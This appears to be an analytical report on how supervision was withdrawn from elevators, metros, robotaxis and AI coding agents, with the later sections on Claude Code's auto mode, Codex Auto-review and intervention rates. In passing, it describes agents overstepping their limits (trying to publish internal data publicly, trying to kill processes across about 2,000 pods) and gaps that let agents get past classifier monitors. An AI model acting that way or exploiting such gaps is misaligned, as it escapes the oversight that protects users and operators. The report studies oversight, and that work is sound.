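A GoA4 train may still have staff on board. According to Community of Metros' *Research*, the standard's definitions assume that any staff member on board has a necessary role, but some lines that can run unattended carry attendants anyway. Wikipedia's *List of driverless train systems* includes the same caveat for its GoA4 entries. The grade therefore indicates what the system can do, and passengers can check for attendants by looking for someone in uniform.

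Even when a metro train has no staff on board, controllers watch it and can stop it, which counts as supervision. Techniques de l'Ingénieur describes GoA4 as having "no human intervention or supervision", which is true on board but misleading for the line as a whole. The change is from one driver per train to a few controllers for a whole line.

### Which change marked the shift

| | When the machine could do the work | When attendants left | Best evidence that they had left |
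|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | About 1900 in small buildings, 1950 in busy offices | In offices, mainly the 1950s and 1960s | Operators disappeared from the payroll |
| Ship engine rooms | 1960s | Ship by ship from the 1960s, for part of the day | Duty rosters with no night watch, on ships with the class notation |
| Metro trains | 1968 for driving, 1981 for the whole trip | 1981 in Kobe and 1983 in Lille; most lines keep drivers | Regular service with no staff on board |

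In all three cases, the machine's abilities were a poor guide to whether it still had an attendant. An automatic elevator in a new office building in 1954 probably still had an operator, and the Victoria line has had both automatic trains and a full roster of drivers for more than half a century. The dates of the rules were not a much better guide. New York's code recognized self-service elevators long before most offices had them, while SOLAS regulated unattended engine rooms some two decades after ships began using them.

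Certificates worked best as signposts where an outsider tested the particular machine, as a surveyor does with a ship. A certificate makes unattended running more likely, because an owner has little reason to pay for the equipment and inspections and still staff the night watch. The duty roster is still needed to confirm that the watch has ended.

The staffing roster is the most direct evidence, but employers seldom publish it. Outsiders can find nearly as good evidence in changes that would make it expensive to bring the attendant back. The Empire State Building's owners were unlikely to spend $2 million and dismiss 65 operators if they thought they might need them again the next year. A metro operator that buys trains without drivers' cabs has made a similar commitment. Such changes would be much stronger evidence than an empty elevator car, since Shirley's televised elevators would have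 had empty cars too. An empty robotaxi is similarly weak evidence, because staff may be helping it remotely.

### Narrow work and open-ended work

All three machines do narrow, repetitive work. An elevator moves between fixed floors in one shaft, and the Otis engineers could describe in five short points how their 1925 system operated. Nobody could write a comparable list for an agent that fixes faults in an online shop, because the next fault may be one no engineer has thought of.

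Engineers also narrowed the work by changing the surroundings. Elevators have enclosed shafts, and metros have tunnels, fences and platform doors. Railways that run through open country have made much slower progress. Forty-five years after Kobe opened, Gurnik, Matowicki and Novak (2026) were still preparing a demonstration of automatic trains on a regional line, where the equipment has to detect what is around the train. At GoA3, the lower of the two grades they are working toward, an attendant stays on board to handle emergencies and the doors. An agent in a sealed copy of the shop is more like the Lille metro, while one with access to the internet and the live customer database is closer to the regional train. Success in the sealed copy is therefore weak evidence that an agent can work unsupervised outside it.

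Failures are also usually easier to contain in the older machines. A stalled elevator or metro train is unpleasant but mostly safe, and everyone on board notices. Ships are a partial exception, since losing the engine near rocks can be disastrous. Stopping an agent doesn't restore the data it has deleted, and a subtle error in code it wrote may go unnoticed for months, which is a reason to keep attendants for longer. Agents also change faster than these machines. A surveyor who returns to a ship a year later will probably find the same engine, while a software company may have replaced the model behind its agent several times, so a certificate for an agent would go out of date much sooner.

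A company can remove the person who approves an AI agent's actions by changing a setting, whereas a metro may need new trains or rebuilt stations to run without attendants. The delay between agents being able to work unsupervised and companies removing the approver could therefore be months instead of decades. The company can also change the setting back the next morning, so the change is much weaker evidence of a lasting shift than dismissing 65 elevator operators.

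## Robotaxis without a safety driver

A robotaxi encounters cyclists, roadworks and other drivers, so its surroundings are far less predictable than a metro train's. Companies therefore began with a safety driver, an employee behind the wheel who took over when the software failed. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now carries passengers in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars can still send requests for help to remote staff, so the empty seat alone doesn't show how much supervision remains.

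### How Waymo emptied the driver's seat

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which lets a company charge passengers. The state's Public Utilities Commission has its own requirements for robotaxi services, as Inside Global Tech notes. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver in June 2026. Six had received a permit to test without a driver, and three had received a permit to deploy driverless cars. Of those three, the paper describes only Waymo as still having a deployment permit.

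Until recently, California set no minimum test distance for moving from one permit to the next. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) now requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars, plus a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The mileage is a low requirement, since Waymo's fleet was covering that distance about every two hours in early 2026.

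Waymo, then Google's self-driving car project, first carried a passenger alone on public roads in Austin in 2015. The passenger, Steve Mahan, was blind. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In a new city, it now typically starts with a specialist behind the wheel, then gives driverless rides to employees, and then admits the public. In Houston, it opened to people on an interest list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. That July, Waymo was also testing a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board again, so it was running supervised and unsupervised cars at the same time.

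In February 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. By November it was giving more than half a million a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

### Why disengagements were a poor measure

For years, the best-known public statistics on self-driving cars came from California's disengagement reports. A disengagement happened when the software failed and the autonomous mode switched off, or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Journalists and investors could rank companies by test miles per disengagement.

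The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The test driver decided in the moment whether safety required a takeover, and the company then reported the event. A company could lower its disengagement rate without improving its software by testing on quieter roads or telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. If two companies each drove 100,000 miles, one in empty suburbs with five disengagements and the other downtown with 50, the second might well have the better software.

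The reports also covered only cars with testing permits, so they left out Waymo's paid rides, which had passed a million a month in California by September 2025. They didn't count a car as disengaged when it got advice from a remote office, because its autonomous mode stayed on. Presto's "non-intervention" rate had a similar gap.

The April 2026 rules abolished disengagement reports. Companies must now report:

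- crashes, whichever permit the car has
- total miles driven
- system failures that made a test driver take over
- hard braking during tests, meaning a drop of at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph) under strong deceleration, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more
- "immobilizations", when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely

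Immobilizations matter most for supervision because the car could not continue without a human driver. Before the change, the DMV learned of them only from news reports and social media. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly. But a stuck car that starts moving again after a remote worker's advice seems to fall outside the definition of an immobilization.

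### What remote staff do

California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a new goal. Suppose a Waymo car comes to a street that firefighters have partly closed. It sends a question to a pool of remote agents, and one of them suggests a path around the obstruction. The car's software keeps driving while it waits and can reject the suggestion.

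The difference between driving a car remotely and advising it matters partly because signals take time to travel. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 milliseconds to its centers in the Philippines. A car going 30 mph travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. That delay is dangerous when a remote driver is trying to brake for a pedestrian, but it makes little difference to advice about a closed road.

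Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for the driverless-truck company Aurora, and the other companies sent letters of their own. Five of the replies show how much the job varies:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Staffing disclosed |
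|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths; specially trained staff could move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training | About 70 on duty at a time, worldwide |
| Tesla | Advise the car or change its path; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Locations only |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, and suggest paths when a car asks | None |
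| May Mobility | Suggest or approve maneuvers outside the car's normal behavior | "A relatively small number" |
| Aurora | Advise only | Locations only |

By this report's definitions, a Waymo car is mostly unsupervised. Waymo replied that its agents do not watch cars for trouble, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. May Mobility's staff sometimes act as approvers, and Zoox's monitoring sounds more like that of a metro control room.

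Waymo told Markey that its ratio of staff to vehicles was confidential, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles, which implies about 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of an agent's time corresponded to about 340 miles of driving. Nobody can drive that far on city streets in an hour, so if the staffing figure is right, the agents cannot have been secretly driving more than a small fraction of the trips.

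The 70 agents could still have been helping on every trip. If each request took an agent 30 seconds (an invented figure, though Waymo says interactions usually last seconds), they could answer 8,400 an hour. The fleet was giving about 2,400 rides an hour, so the agents could have handled three requests per ride. The actual number of requests would show how much the cars rely on people, but all seven companies refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

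The companies argue that remote advice can't make a car do something dangerous because the software checks the advice first. As a counterexample, Markey's office cites federal investigators' finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote human agent.

### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with no one in the driver's seat but with an employee, called the safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. An observer who looked only at the driver's seat would have wrongly concluded that Tesla had caught up with Waymo.

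Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced in January 2026 that the Austin service was removing its monitors. In its reply to Markey two months later, Tesla described "a fully autonomous rideshare service" that had been running since June 2025. But most of the cars still had a monitor in the front passenger seat around that time, according to a techyes news story (2026).

The first good signs that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were running fully unsupervised came in August, seven months after Musk's announcement, from the founder of Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows the fleet. *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (IT之家, 2026) and *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) both reported this only as a possibility.

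On September 3, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million "unsupervised" miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). "Unsupervised" here means without a monitor in the car. A million miles is a short record, since Waymo was driving that far every two days in February.

Tesla made a more convincing move the same day, when it put dozens of Cybercabs on Austin's streets. *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that the cars have no steering wheel or brake pedal, so Tesla can't easily put a driver back in them. It can still put a human monitor in the passenger seat, and its remote staff can drive the cars slowly.

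### Crashes and insurance claims

The largest study of driverless safety is Waymo's own. Waymo calculates that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 3.77 per million miles. By that estimate, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer in total, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

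Waymo counts its own cars' crashes using the reports that federal rules require. It calculates the human crash rate from police records in the same cities, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate because the federal road safety agency estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the adjustment accounts for only part of the reduction. The exclusion of freeways from the human figures is a bigger limitation.

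The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute is more independent than Waymo, although Waymo's safety page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

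People file insurance claims to get compensation, so the count doesn't depend on whether the police wrote a report, and liability usually depends on fault. According to AI CERTs' summary of a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, there were nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. That was 86% to 92% below the rates for comparable human drivers, depending on the type of claim. One or two more injury claims would have changed the injury figure considerably. Insurers have no comparable record for software agents.

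Both kinds of evidence measure how safe the whole service is, including the remote staff who respond to the software's queries, so they can't show how much of that safety comes from the software alone. They do make it more plausible that Waymo could remove its drivers and stay in business, since a company whose cars crashed often would soon face lawsuits and lose its permits.

### The freeway ban

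On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger service (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026).

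Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. It then stopped all driverless freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Its cars kept running on city streets.

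Before April 2026, the DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. It used them against Waymo's former rival Cruise in 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the company allegedly stopped a video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run without a driver, and its owner, General Motors, closed the robotaxi service. Under the new rules, the DMV can instead limit where, when and in what weather the cars drive, limit their number, or require an employee in the vehicle. It restricted Waymo's roads but did not require an employee in the car, which suggests it still trusted the cars on ordinary streets.

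### Can a company fake an empty seat?

A passenger can hail a robotaxi and see whether an employee is in the car, whereas Presto's and Nate's customers had no such way to check for human workers. But a company could move its safety drivers to an office and have each one watch a car through its cameras. To passengers, these cars would look the same as unsupervised ones, and the company would still employ about as many people.

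Whether a company could plausibly have one person remotely watching each car depends on the size of its fleet. Watching one car around the clock takes just over four people working 40 hours a week. A company with 30 cars would need 126 employees, which investors might fund for a year or two, but a company with 3,000 cars would need 12,600. Waymo's empty seats are therefore strong evidence that it no longer has one person per car, while the empty seats in a few dozen Cybercabs are weaker evidence. Tesla has replied that its remote staff connect only when the software assigns them to a car that needs help, but outsiders can't test that without staff numbers.

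An inspector could check a company's remote assistance. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's, spent several days at one of its centers, and confirmed that the remote assistants were advising cars and not driving them. Waymo probably paid for the audit. California now requires companies to train their remote assistants and tell the DMV about them, but the new reports do not appear to include how often cars request advice.

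## Claude Code stops asking for approval by default

In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent skips routine permission prompts, and a second AI model reviews its riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default less than five months after previewing it, while Waymo took five years to get from its first solo passenger to a driverless service open to the public. How much supervision the change removed depends on how carefully people had been reading the prompts, and on whether they now check the work at some other point.

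### From prompts to auto mode

Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction, such as one to run a test or delete a folder). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this a safe default but says it stopped developers from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the two ways developers could avoid the prompts. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates its tools but needs new configuration for each new capability. Or they could start it with a flag called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which turned off the prompts without replacing them.

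Auto mode was meant as a middle course, and Anthropic extended it in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Preview for customers on the Team plan |
| July 10 | Available to all Claude Code users as an option |
| August 14 | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| September 25–28 | Default for new interactive sessions on every plan, including Enterprise |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

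In August, Anthropic excluded its largest customers from the change so that their administrators could review it. It extended the change to them in late September, according to its release notes, about a week after it stopped charging them for the second model's work.

As of December, Claude Code starts in auto mode when a developer at a large company opens it in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, provided the software is up to date and nobody has chosen another setting. Administrators can turn auto mode off for the whole company. Organizations that use Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still get approval prompts by default. In October, Anthropic promised to email enterprise administrators before changing the default in the other Claude apps.

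Scripts that run Claude Code with nobody at the keyboard also start in "manual" mode. Because nobody is there to give approval, Claude Code refuses any action that needs it unless someone has allowed that kind of action in advance. Manual mode therefore doesn't mean that a person is supervising these runs more closely.

### What happens to one action

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks the agent to fix a fault in the checkout and goes to lunch. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code handles each action in this order:

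1. It applies any rules that the developer or the company has written. A rule can forbid an action, allow it, or require a prompt for it even in auto mode. Auto mode suspends the broadest permissions, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let almost anything through.
2. It lets the agent read files, and edit those in the project folder, without further review. A few protected files are exceptions.
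3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, the second model, which looks for actions that are destructive, go beyond what the user asked for, or reach systems it has no reason to trust.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets a reason and usually finds a safer route or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

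The agent's edit to the checkout code goes through at step 2, so the classifier never reviews it. The classifier checks for dangerous actions, not the quality of the fix. By default, it blocks the agent from releasing the new version to customers unless the developer specifically asked for the release. In Anthropic's example, a general request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite a branch's history, but telling it to "force-push this branch" does. The shop's developer may therefore return from lunch to find the fix finished and the agent asking whether to release it.

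The classifier also catches agents that improvise. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

### People against the classifier

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous would actually run. The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

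| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If real developers behave like these testers, keeping the prompts on top of the classifier would require a lot of clicking and add very little protection.

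The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate in ordinary use. Part of it may arise because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they make up more of the later sample.

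The artificial setting probably made the testers look worse. They had less to lose by approving a command that deleted a database, because they weren't working on their own projects. Being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual, but that seems a weaker influence than having real customers' data at stake. Still, even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

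A more serious problem is that a classifier could score 100% by blocking everything, and Anthropic's account of the experiment has no figure for the harmless commands it blocked. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. The classifier is clearly not blocking everything, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

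These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they can't show how often either mode causes harm. If, to use invented numbers, the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would appear in about six manual and seven auto mode sessions per 10,000, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their own mode at that time, and those who chose auto mode may have been more skilled or given the agent safer work. But auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, so the same number of harmful sessions would mean less harm per action. The experiment is much stronger evidence because it gave the testers and the classifier the same commands.

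Anthropic ran or commissioned all this research while arguing for its own product, and it benefits when agents work for longer. It did bring in two outside firms. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, which went from missing 12% of attacks to missing 7%.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With the permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection in that test came from the models themselves.

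### Had supervision already lapsed?

Many developers had stopped answering approval prompts well before August. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. As of June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to pre-approve some shell commands, often so broad that it allowed almost anything. Some of the bypassed sessions may have run in isolated containers, where skipping the prompts is reasonable.

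If a quarter of sessions had no prompts, and users in all the others caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, people would have stopped only about one dangerous command in ten. Based on this rough estimate, Anthropic's case that human approval had become a formality is fairly strong for individual commands, but not for plans, 39% of which users rejected.

However, the new default automatically changed sessions only for people who had never chosen a mode and were still getting prompts. Anyone who had set Claude Code to bypass the checks kept that setting, although Anthropic offered some of them a one-time switch. Some of the people whose sessions changed had been approving commands by reflex, but any who read each command carefully lost a real check unless they noticed the change and switched back.

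Prompts also kept people nearby. An agent that stops every few minutes needs someone to restart it, and even a careless approver might notice that it was working on the wrong database. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Much of that increase comes simply from removing the prompts, so it doesn't show that the agent has become more reliable, but longer runs do make it practical to leave the agent unattended. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, let an agent run from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning.

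The agent apparently ran without human supervision for those seven hours, while a classifier checked its actions. Nuro's engineers still review the finished pull requests before the code is used. Adobe's engineers do the same for agents that build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries in auto mode. At both companies, people now check the result instead of each action. Some companies have started to drop that later review too.

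Users also bring back the prompts for certain work. The same Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when the agent can change live infrastructure. The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

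The new default probably ended an approval check that many people had already abandoned and made it easier for the rest to leave the agent unattended.

### Codex still asks, but less often than it seems

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by contrast, runs by default in a sandbox that the computer's operating system enforces, with network access turned off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It can edit files and run routine commands in the current project, but it must ask the user before going further. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its manual page on permissions, recommended starting with this mode for most tasks.

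Codex has had its own version of auto mode, called Auto-review, since April. A separate agent answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't expand the sandbox. Users of the desktop app have to enable Auto-review in the settings and then select it. They can also enable full access, which removes the sandbox and the approvals.

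Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex:

| | Default mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without approval | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| Went to the user for approval | 720 | 0 |
| Went to the reviewing agent | 0 | 720, of which it denied 7 |
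| Ended with the agent stopping to ask the user | – | 3 |

Even in the mode that asks for approval, about 93% of the actions would have run without a prompt. Codex's default and Claude Code's auto mode may therefore feel similar to users most of the time, with the agent working for long stretches without interrupting them. They differ mainly in what limits the agent. Codex's default sets a fixed boundary and has a person approve actions that cross it, while auto mode relies on a model's judgment, and users can add a sandbox.

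In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, prefers the fixed boundary of a sandbox. He distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection because a model may not give the same answer every time. He also points out that auto mode would let an agent install any software package on the project's own list, even one an attacker had tampered with. A sandbox has gaps too, since an agent can delete the project files inside it without asking for approval.

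OpenAI is also cautious about its reviewer, Auto-review. In tests with synthetic cases, it caught 90.3% of the actions in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible, but testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can't see what an agent does inside the sandbox, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. They hope agents will one day have the same permissions as employees, and joke in a footnote that this "far future" could come as soon as late 2026.

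The same agent can also have different defaults in different products. In April 2026, T3 Code, a small independent tool that can run Codex, started sessions with full access and no approval prompts by default, according to its manual page, *Runtime modes*. Users who wanted prompts had to choose the "supervised" mode. Someone who knew only that a developer was using Codex therefore couldn't tell whether it was asking for permission.

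### What a default shows

A vendor adds an option when it thinks some customers want it. Changing a default usually affects many more people, because it applies to everyone who does nothing, and the vendor can expect more of the blame when something goes wrong. The change is also easy to verify, since anyone can install Claude Code and see which mode it starts in, and the technology press covered it the day it took effect (e.g. Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). Presto's investors had no comparable way to check the company's "non-intervention" rate.

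But an option can become normal practice without becoming the default. By late April, Auto-review accounted for most use of Codex's desktop app within OpenAI, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process). An outsider who looked only at the default would have thought that OpenAI's staff still approved most requests themselves.

A company can also set a permissive default while risking little itself. T3 Code, a small tool, could give agents far more freedom than Anthropic did, with no second model to check them, because its users bear most of the damage when an agent deletes something important. Anthropic has put more at risk. It pays for the classifier's work on its subscription plans, and it made auto mode the default for its own staff. In one long internal session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and lined up deletions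 that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran, but a miss would have been expensive for Anthropic. This suggests that the company trusts the classifier more than its engineers' manual approvals. Still, it can easily reverse the decision by turning auto mode off from its servers, and a user can leave the mode by pressing two keys.

A default can also keep its name while its rules change. In March, auto mode's rules, as quoted by Willison, blocked agents from pushing code directly to a project's main branch because doing so "bypasses pull request review". Anthropic's current rules allow it. The classifier still checks such a push for leaked passwords and other dangers, and it blocks agents from merging a pull request that no person has approved. But if the shop releases whatever reaches its main branch, and its code-hosting service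 doesn't require a review, an agent's fix could now reach customers without anyone reading it. The shop can require a prompt before each push, but the simplest rule for this covers only commands that begin with "git push", and an agent can write the same command in other ways.

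## How often people interrupt an agent

People can step in whether or not an agent asks them to. The intervention rate is the number of times they stop, correct or take over from a machine per action, task, hour or mile. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) contains some of the most detailed public figures for AI agents.

### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic had two sources. Its sample of almost a million actions by customers' agents covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't link the actions into sessions. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product that people use mostly for software.

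The researchers couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so Claude scored each customer action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Releasing bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. It isn't obvious why autonomous trading would be less risky than releasing bug fixes. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, and it couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

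Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. But this is a percentage of individual actions, so an agent that reads 200 files and then emails a customer adds 200 harmless actions to the sample and only one irreversible action.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real-world use. In a pilot, the company let three outside groups design their own studies, but it still collected the data for them.

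### Why more interruptions can accompany more autonomy

Claude Code users with 750 sessions of experience used full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Suppose the online shop's agent is about to edit the wrong file. A new user who reads every prompt rejects the edit and doesn't need to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off sees the edit happen and stops the agent. Both catch the error, but experienced users interrupt more often, which fits Anthropic's explanation that people move from approving each action to watching the agent work.

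That is plausible, but the experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from their first week.

An interruption is good evidence that somebody was watching, but people can also watch without interrupting. In the 91% of turns that experienced users didn't interrupt, they may have been following every step or away from the screen. If people go from approving each action to watching and then to walking away, the interruption rate should rise and later fall. A rate of 5% could therefore come from a beginner who approves every action or an expert who is seldom there.

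Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. If those shares hold for experienced users, such users interrupted to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. But they pushed back against the agent's response after about 46% of prompts, so most of their objections came after the agent had stopped. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers began overseeing their agents while configuring them and planning the work, which an interruption rate also doesn't measure.

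### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%) and to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

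*SWE-chat* found the reverse, with users interrupting more often than the agent stopped to ask. The two studies drew on different users and may have defined a question differently, so it is unclear which pattern is typical. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

How often software interrupts its user is partly a product decision. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that its software interrupts the user in about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode. Anthropic's 9% figure instead measures how often users interrupt the software. Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and sends the agent the reason, and the agent can often find another way to do the task without involving the user. Users may see few interruptions because the classifier is checking the agent's actions.

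### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

If an intervention is a response to either a real error or a false alarm, then

interventions per action = (error rate × share of errors noticed) + (share of correct actions × false alarm rate).

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong and its users never raise a false alarm. If they notice half the errors, they intervene on 1% of actions. If they grow bored and notice only a tenth, they intervene on 0.2%. The rate has fallen fivefold and the agent is no better. An agent that really had become five times more reliable would produce the same rate:

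| Per 10,000 actions | Errors | Interventions | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Users notice a tenth of errors instead of half | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Agent makes a fifth as many errors | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows are indistinguishable by interventions alone, although users miss nine times as many errors in one as in the other. Attention can fall a lot in practice, as it seems to have done among Anthropic's paid testers when prompts accumulated. California's disengagement reports had a similar flaw, since a test driver who took over less often might only have been less careful.

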